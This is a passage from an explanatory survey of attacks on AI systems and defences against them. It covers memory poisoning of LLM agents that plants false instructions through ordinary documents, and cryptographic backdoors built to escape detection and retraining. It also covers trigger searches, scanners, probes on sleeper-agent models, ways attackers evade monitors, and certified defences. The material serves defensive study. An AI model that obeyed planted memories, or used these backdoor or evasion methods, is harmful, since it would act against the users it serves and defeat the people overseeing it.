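Retrieval databases often use the same kind of search as an assistant's memory. One poisoned document in a company's shared database can affect every employee who asks about its subject, while a memory in a personal assistant affects one user. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) recount in *MemoryDojo* that researchers studied attacks on these databases before they turned to memory that an agent writes for itself. Some of the early work made strong assumptions about how the attacker would insert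 the text. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about an attack that needs only ordinary queries to the agent. The attack's inventors claimed that it planted memories more than 95% of the time, but they had tested it largely in idealised conditions.

### Six models tested with planted memories

Pulipaka's team tested all three stages on six recent models. They assembled 700 test cases, each pairing a realistic document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory for the attacker to plant. The false memory was about the user's beliefs or preferences in 500 cases and about actions an agent should take in the other 200. The team then used an automated search to find wording that the attacker could add to any document.

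When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false beliefs and preferences and 91.5% of the false instructions about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the beliefs and preferences and 6.5% of the instructions. A separate program that decided what to save saved fewer of them, and the rates for beliefs and preferences fell to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% with Claude. The wording of the attack also matters a great deal. An older attack that hid the false memory in a fake user review succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude when the models managed their own memory.

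The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. The table gives the range across the six models.

| | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: system retrieved the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: model used it, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
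| Agent task: system retrieved the memory | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: model used it, once retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Conversation: all three stages succeeded | 41.0–73.9% | 0–1.0% |
| Agent task: all three stages succeeded | 3.0–66.0% | 0–5.0% |

The attack therefore depends heavily on the subject of the later task. The 3.0% comes from Claude, which rarely saved the instructions about actions. When Claude did retrieve one for a related task, it followed the instruction 60% of the time. Warnings in the models' standing instructions reduced how often some models saved false memories, but attacks redesigned to get around the warnings still worked on others.

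Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases. This shows the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. But they had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so 24 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often a new attack would work.

Yang and colleagues followed the effects for longer. They added a false instruction to one tool result in an agent's first task, then gave the agent up to 60 tasks in total. They tested five memory systems this way. When the tasks were a mix of banking, travel, messaging and office work, the instruction worked less often on tasks outside its own field, and its influence faded over time in four of the five systems.

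A long history of genuine conversations weakened the attack further, because the planted entry was then only one of many the agent could retrieve. After about 50 such conversations, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in the most affected system, 45% of task sequences still contained at least one successful attack.

### Deleting the false memory

Deleting a false note from memory can remove its influence on the model's answers, which unlearning methods struggle to do for poisoned training data. In the second equation, the note affects the answer only through *M*′. If someone deletes the note and everything derived from it, the model receives the same input as if the attack had never happened. This is as good as retraining from scratch and takes almost no computation. With poisoned weights, even when Pawelczyk's team gave an unlearning method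 every poisoned sample, the model could remain damaged.

An investigator can also read a memory store, which is useful because here too an agent can seem safe when it is not. In one of Yang's banking runs, the store held the complete false instruction, but the search returned only facts that omitted it. Reading the store would have revealed the instruction, which tests of the agent's answers would have missed.

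Attempts to repair an assistant's memory often fail or delete genuine memories as well. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. They then asked each agent to check its memory against trusted files and delete only what was unsafe, without telling it which entry was false. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but did so without losing any of the genuine memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. With the same model and memory system, changing the agent software lowered the second figure from 87.6% to 21.2%, so a result for one product is a poor guide to another.

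False instructions are also hard to remove because an agent that acts on one may save a record of what it did that repeats the instruction. When Yang's team used attacks tuned to each memory system, between 37% and 63% of the tasks that retrieved the false instruction retrieved a copy of it, with or without the original. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place.

Some systems keep outdated entries and mark them as revoked. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test in which none of five memory systems followed such marks in every case. Two of them could return both the old record and its replacement, with the old one ranked first, although one did so only after the testers switched off a default filter.

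### Provenance, snapshots and expiry dates

A provenance record states where each memory came from. If a web page turns out to be malicious, the owner can find every entry that came from it and, if the system also records which entries it used to write others, the copies as well. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 poisoned entries, and scored them with

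score = [2*EU* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

where *E* is the share of poison removed, *U* the share of useful memory kept and *R* a measure of whether the poison stays away. Doing nothing makes *E* zero and wiping the store makes *U* zero, so both score 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the poison consisted of plausible false statements. Munirathinam built both the tool and the test, so these figures need independent confirmation.

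Deletion by source failed completely when the false instruction was part of an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. Deleting the entry would also have deleted the true part, so he recommends setting such entries aside for a person to review. The "Summarize with AI" buttons pose a different problem because their request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a provenance record might list the user as its source.

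A snapshot is a saved copy of the assistant's whole memory. It helps when nobody can tell which entries are false, if someone knows roughly when the attack happened. Suppose an attacker plants a false memory on day 10 and the owner discovers it on day 40. Restoring the snapshot from day 9 removes the false memory and all its copies, but also everything the assistant has learned about the user since then. With good provenance records, the owner could put back the later entries that did not depend on the attack.

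An expiry date on a stored memory limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack. Chen's team give the example of a supplier's document with a payment instruction valid until 30 June. The assistant saves the account details but not the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. An automatic deadline would have prevented this. But an attack can still work until the deadline, and a copy of the memory with a new date could prolong it. Short deadlines also delete genuine preferences, which the user would have to enter again.

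Few systems offer these repairs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 provided any way to roll back. None of the works it classified reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required.

### Data already sent and actions already taken

If Rehberger's demonstration had been a real attack, deleting the planted memory would have stopped further conversations from leaking, but the attacker would still have had those already leaked. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a false memory led an agent to send a summary of a home's locks, cameras and network to an outside repair group. The homeowner could change the passwords, but the recipients would still have the rest of the information.

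*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) extends rollback to the agent's work by tracing which steps depended on the faulty memory and repeating only those. This can correct a report or a calculation, but it can't recall an email that someone has read. The same trace could also show which payments to query and which recipients to contact.

A reversible action may become permanent if the agent loses the access it had when it acted. For example, an agent might share a folder while it has temporary administrator rights and be unable to withdraw the link after those rights end. The survey found no benchmark that tests this situation.

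## Whether a hidden backdoor can be detected

An investigator can't read a model's weights entry by entry, as they could an assistant's memory. Someone who buys a model can only test its answers or look for statistical oddities in its weights and internal calculations. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can build backdoors that such checks would miss, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Detectors have still found many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models, but these were mostly simple ones not designed to evade the detector.

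### Backdoors made from digital signatures

In the main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company secretly plans to sell applicants small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

It can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. Whoever holds the secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but has no feasible way to forge one. The backdoor works as follows:

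1. The company trains an honest loan model and adds a signature checker containing the public key.
2. The checker treats most of each application as a message and some of its minor digits as a possible signature.
3. An ordinary application has no valid signature, so the honest model decides.
4. To get a loan approved, the company writes the answer it wants into one position, signs the application with its secret key and puts the signature in the minor digits. The checker accepts the signature, and the model gives the answer written there.

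The bank can send the model as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a digital signature to find one on which the backdoored model and the version without the backdoor give different results. An applicant who has bought one altered application can't work out how to alter another.

Further training is unlikely to remove the backdoor. The checker's output is the same for every unsigned application, so its weights usually have a gradient of zero, like the trigger weight in the toy classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect an entire network from further training by building it from three copies that vote on each answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that the training had no effect.

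The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The paper concedes that someone who can look inside the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. An inspector who noticed an unexplained signature checker could reject the model without finding an input that triggers the backdoor.

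### When the inspector has the weights

A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers much simpler models. In one, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of cosines. The developer draws their weights at random and trains only the output layer. To plant the backdoor, the developer draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern and follows the rest of the procedure honestly.

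For an input *x*, each feature is cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *g* and *b* are random. The developer picks a secret vector *s* and draws each *g* so that *g*·*s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*) + π) = −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

The model approves or rejects according to the sign of a weighted sum of these features. Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, which reverses the decision.

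Telling these weights from honestly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Some cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard. A similar backdoor for another one-layer network, which uses random ReLU units instead of cosines, depends on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in random data. This problem is called sparse PCA, and researchers connect it to the planted clique problem.

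This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, then use it on any other application. The researchers left open whether the backdoor survives further training. The proof does not cover language models, because they have many layers and all of them are trained.

NIST (2025) describes these backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", which is stronger than what the paper proves. The paper's guarantee is computational, meaning that no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can do noticeably better than guessing. An information-theoretic guarantee would hold even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Here, an inspector with unlimited time could try every possible signature until the checker accepted one. An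 efficient method for solving the underlying problems would also end the guarantee. NIST does add the condition "if proven practical".

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than a dishonest developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could more easily reconstruct a rule based on one secret position as the attack became more successful. When the rule was based on a cryptographically hard problem, the model never learned it and the attack failed.

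Kaneko proves that reconstructing a backdoor's rule from a representative sample of its triggers is feasible, but defenders seldom have such a sample. The result also does not show how to detect a backdoor in the first place.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

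Their simplest example is a faulty program for adding numbers modulo *n*, where the count returns to zero on reaching *n*. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u* and asks it for

(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

With *n* = 100, *x* = 7, *y* = 5 and *u* = 38, the program calculates 45, then 67, then 45 + 67 = 12 (mod 100). All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time. The user never learns which inputs were faulty. A backdoor on one particular sum has little effect, because the program almost never receives that sum.

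The trick works because addition lets the user rebuild one answer from answers to random questions. The 2024 proofs extend it to tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). Recognising a face or answering a question in English has no known structure of this kind. Even where the method applies, it guarantees only that answers are accurate on average and essentially the same as a clean model's, not that every answer is right. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

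A simpler defence adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper found that this works only if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. The 2024 paper adds that a dishonest developer can corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen target, which makes the average wrong too.

For language models, the evidence that backdoors can be removed without first being detected still comes from experiments. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, worked better than earlier methods at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. That result applies only to the models tested.

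### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Backdoors can be hard to detect even when the attacker uses no cryptography. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the correct label "cat" in place. The trained classifier was then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. The altered training pictures are hard to identify as an attack because their labels are correct and a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph.

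Khaddaj and colleagues also found that an attacker may not need to poison any training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers had the same effect for "deer" in another dataset. These natural features work just like planted triggers. The researchers conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Each kind of method for finding poisoned training examples can therefore fail in its own way.

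| What the defence assumes | How an attacker can get around it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network | Design the poison so that the groups overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | Use a larger but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data | Use poisoned examples with correct labels |

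Researchers have carried out the first of these as an adaptive attack, and it worked. Khaddaj's team instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which each additional example changes the model most. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. Their detector worked against a range of standard attacks, but it can't distinguish planted features from natural ones, so it could also remove genuine examples that the model needs.

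### Searching for a trigger

Testers can search for a trigger by running a finished model on many inputs, but they cannot try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10^20 times the age of the universe.

A trigger is far easier to find if a partly correct version has a partial effect. If each correct token makes the model slightly more likely to misbehave, a tester could find the tokens one position at a time, in at most 10 positions × 50,000 possible tokens = 500,000 tests. This method doesn't work against a signature checker, because a nearly valid signature fails just like a random one.

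Backdoors that a model learns from examples usually have less exact triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A tester may therefore need to find only one of many working inputs. But *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes "meta-triggers" such as a topic or a style of sentence. No single string of tokens defines these, so even a long list of strings may not include an example.

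Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, tested how well people can search for backdoor triggers in practice. They planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 chat models with 7 billion weights. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model comply. To make the backdoors strong, they poisoned 25% of the safety-training data. Competitors had the models' weights and a second model that rated how harmful each answer was. The competitors knew that every model had a backdoor and that its trigger contained no spaces, and they had to submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens.

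Twelve teams submitted entries. The best entry recovered about 91% of the effect of the real triggers, as measured by the total harmfulness score, the second 84% and the third 65%. Five teams recovered less than a quarter. The second-place team found one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

The two leading teams relied on the fact that all five models came from the same original. They compared the numbers that represented each token in the different models and looked for tokens whose numbers had changed unusually much. For four of the models, this reduced the winning team's list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. The number of possible five-token strings fell from 3 × 10^22 to between 39 million and 916 million. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real customer is unlikely to have several models made from the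 same original with different backdoors. The third-placed team did not use this comparison.

For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and made the answers even more harmful than the trigger did. Such a string is useful for finding weaknesses in a model, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. Safety-trained models have weaknesses that nobody planted, so a similar search might also succeed on a clean model. The organisers could not measure how often this happens, because all five models in the competition had backdoors. They also did not design their triggers to evade the teams' methods.

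### Scanners for finished models

The largest effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare with, but the signs of a backdoor become insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that causes it. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

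TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", accidental weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, such as a model's learned association between cows and grass. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until their developers substantially reworked them. The executive summary gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate. According to the summary, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

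Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner suggests this verdict is too broad. Language models can memorise training text, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and looks for pieces of the poisoned examples in the output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, a more varied kind of output.

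The scanner depends on the model repeating something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the text-generation step, and the trigger was a concept instead of a fixed string. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could adapt by using a trigger that can take many forms or by training the model not to repeat the poisoned text.

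Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among 13, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 21%. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% and someone scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. The scanner would flag about 9 of the backdoored models and 100 of the clean ones, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false.

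A detector's false-alarm rate can also depend on how developers train their models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. The original version flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test, including some with camouflage. But for one family of models, the alarm threshold depended on a single clean model.

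### Monitoring a model in use

A scanner has to find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger, but a monitor can try to stop the model from acting on the trigger when it appears.

In 2024 Anthropic tried this on its sleeper agents, the models that it had trained to misbehave on cue, by using linear probes. A probe turns the model's internal activations into a single score:

score = *d* · *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction that researchers find by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of text. Generic pairs with no information about the trigger were enough to find a useful direction. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

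That figure is not a false-alarm rate. If the two sets of scores formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of exactly 99% would let a monitor catch 95% of the dangerous prompts while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. A service that handles a million ordinary prompts a day would then get 50,000 false alarms a day. With an AUROC of 99.9%, it would get about 3,000 while catching the same share of dangerous prompts.

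The probes also depend on misbehaviour having a recognisable direction in the activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that this may not hold for another family of models or for a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe. Anthropic's researchers had built the sleeper agents themselves, so they knew which prompts contained the trigger when they measured the probes' accuracy. The same is true of *LLM Forensics* (2026), which used internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Some features that responded to the trigger did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

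Some tests of monitors are very small. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model and 40 answers to five questions, with the trigger present for 20 of the answers. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the other 20, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, or higher still, because answers to the same question are not independent.

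Many systems save time by having a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the acceptance rate to look for backdoors. When a backdoor changes the main model's behaviour, the draft model's guesses become less accurate and the rate falls. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered prompts had acceptance rates in the normal range. False alarms came mostly from short answers, for which the rate can be low by chance.

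This works only if the draft model is clean. If the draft has learned the same backdoor, both models will produce the same malicious answer and the acceptance rate will stay high. A developer could unknowingly disable the monitor this way by distilling the draft from a suspect main model, using data that contain the trigger.

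## What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence rests on a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, whereas a scanner or monitor can fail against an attack unlike the ones its developers tried. The proof usually concerns one prediction at a time. For example, it might show that a classifier will label a particular photograph "stop sign" as long as an attacker inserts no more than 30 training examples. The next photograph needs its own proof, which may cover only two inserted examples or none.

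A certified prediction can still be wrong. If a classifier labels a dog as a cat and no change within the limit would alter that label, the wrong label is certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for an attack of a given size. If certified accuracy is 60%, the other 40% of test inputs are misclassified or uncertified, and an attacker may be able to choose among them.

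### Voting against poisoned training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, protect a classifier from poisoning by dividing the training data among many models. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. A hash function, here a fixed calculation on each training example, assigns the example to one of *k* parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All *k* models vote on every new input, and the most common answer wins.

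The design resembles SISA, the sharded training that speeds up unlearning, but here nobody has to find or delete the poison. An attacker who inserts one example changes one part, so at most one model changes its vote. At worst that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The certified number of insertions is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

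Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the leading answer and its strongest rival, and *t* is 0 if the leader wins ties and 1 if it loses them. Suppose 250 models cast 140 votes for "stop sign", 80 for "speed limit" and 30 for other labels. If 30 models switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit", the two labels tie at 110 votes each. The certificate therefore covers 30 insertions if "stop sign" wins ties and 29 if it loses them.

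Inserting or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because it removes one version and inserts another, which the hash function may assign to a different part. A certificate for 30 insertions therefore covers only 15 altered examples.

The proof depends on details that don't matter in ordinary training. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one example could move every later one to a different part and affect every model. So an example's part must depend only on the example itself. Training on the same examples must also give the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

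The developer's data do not have to be clean. The theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by at most ρ examples, so if an attacker inserted up to 30 of the developer's examples, training without them would have given the same answer. For that prediction, the developer gets the result unlearning is supposed to deliver, without knowing which examples were poisoned.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that DPA also protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The certificate for a picture containing a trigger, as for any other input, shows only that models trained on clean data would have given the same answer. If the trigger, such as a tennis ball, would fool those models too, the certified answer will be wrong.

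Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. The table gives the largest attack for which at least half the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | Parts | Average examples per part | Certified insertions or removals | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
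| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.52% |

Digits are so easy to classify that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. Splitting the training data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, which is *k*/2 for *k* parts, but on a harder dataset like CIFAR-10 it leaves each model with too little data to learn from. With 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 was wrong on more than half the pictures even without an attack.

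A narrower threat model gives much larger certificates. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the pictures without their labels, then use labels only from its own part of the training data. With this method, half the CIFAR-10 test pictures were certified against 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89%. The certificates do not apply if the attacker also changes the pictures. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improved on DPA for general poisoning by using each example in several models.

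### Adding noise to protect against altered inputs

DPA does not protect against an attacker who alters the input instead of the training data. Randomized smoothing protects against such alterations up to a limited size. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers, so those changes make little difference to how often each label appears.

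The limit is on the length of the attacker's change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, and *p*A and *p*B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels under that noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

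The proof uses the worst classifier that would still give the leading label 90% of the time. With two labels, this classifier has a flat boundary between them, 1.28 standard deviations from the original picture, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. A change of length 0.5 is one standard deviation, which leaves the picture 0.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The leading label's share falls to 61%, which is still a majority. At a length of 0.64, the share reaches 50% and the label no longer leads. For any other classifier with the same 90% figure, the leading label's share after the same change is at least as high.

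Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is at most about 1.9 when σ is 0.5, because the developer can be 99.9% confident only that *p*A is above about 0.99993.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues improved the method by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove most of the noise before classification. Their system processed 825 CIFAR-10 pictures a second on one chip, so certifying a picture using 100,000 noisy copies would take about two minutes. The table compares results on ImageNet's full-sized photographs. Accuracy without an attack is in brackets.

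| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The classifier used in 2022 scored 88.6% on its own, so smoothing lowered accuracy even without an attack. The 2022 figures are probably no longer the best. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than diffusion-based smoothing, especially at large radii, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also claims a new record on ImageNet. Speed remains a problem. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) ran 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading diffusion-based systems but did not match their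 certified accuracy.

All of these radii are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each value it covers by 100 levels makes a change of length about 14, which none of these certificates would cover. Certified radii are also inherently small when the limit applies to each colour value instead of the total change, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

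### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing works with any classifier because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier calculates its answer. Other methods use the network's structure and can give guarantees that hold with certainty, without running the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of the input.

One type of certified defence limits how far the output can move when the input changes. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score. If the score is 0.8 and can change by at most *K* times the length of the attacker's change to the input, then no change shorter than 0.8/*K*, the certified radius, can reverse the decision. Multiplying the bounds for the layers gives a bound for the whole network. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by up to 20%, *K* is 1.2^32, or about 340, and the certified radius is only about 0.002.

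*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps *K*, the most a network can stretch a change to its input, at 1 by building the network from operations that never stretch a change, such as rotations. Its models have up to 2 billion weights, far more than most earlier networks of this kind. On ImageNet, the largest had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, where diffusion-based smoothing had reached 54.3% in 2022. The version trained for radius 1 classified only 41% of unattacked images correctly.

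Formal verification is a more ambitious approach, in which software tries to prove that a finished network has a given property, such as "no input in this region changes the label", or to find a counterexample. The property need not concern an attack. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe tests on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and running power grids, but they still call neural network verification an open problem.

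The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, though its inclusion does not mean that any tool could verify it. Language models use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify. For one image-classification test, the team that proposed it shrank the two transformers to only about 70,000 weights each to make verification easier. The transformers classified about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the attacker could change each pixel value by only one brightness level. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also notes that most formal verification methods work only on models much smaller than those in use.

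The proof also has to match the software people run. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels may get one label in the proof and the other in practice. The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 to deal with such cases. They also deducted 150 points for a wrong result and awarded 10 for a correct one.

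### Certifying a model against 250 documents

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents. To certify an answer against *m* insertions by voting, a developer needs a gap of at least 2*m* votes. If the leading answer gets a share *a* of the votes and the runner-up gets *b*, the number of models must be at least

*k* = 2*m* / (*a* − *b*)

For 250 documents, the developer therefore needs at least 500 models even if they always agree, or 501 if the leader loses ties. If the votes split 56% to 32%, as in the stop-sign example, the developer needs 2,084 models.

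Each of the 500 models would train on 1/500 of the data. Souly's largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, compared with 13 billion for a single model trained on the whole dataset. With a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, each model would get 20 billion, enough for about a billion weights. Total training compute need not rise, because the models together train on the same amount of text as one large model. But all 500 have to run for every answer, and a vote can't supply knowledge or skills that the small models lack.

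A better method might need fewer models, but perhaps not far fewer. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence against poisoning. Researchers could then reduce the 500 by some factor, but they would still have to trade off resisting more poison against giving each model enough data.

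### Certificates for generated text

Votes are harder to count when models answer in free text than when they choose from a short list of labels. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) gives the example of a question about the highest mountain, to which models might answer "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest". All three are correct, but a simple vote would count them as different answers.

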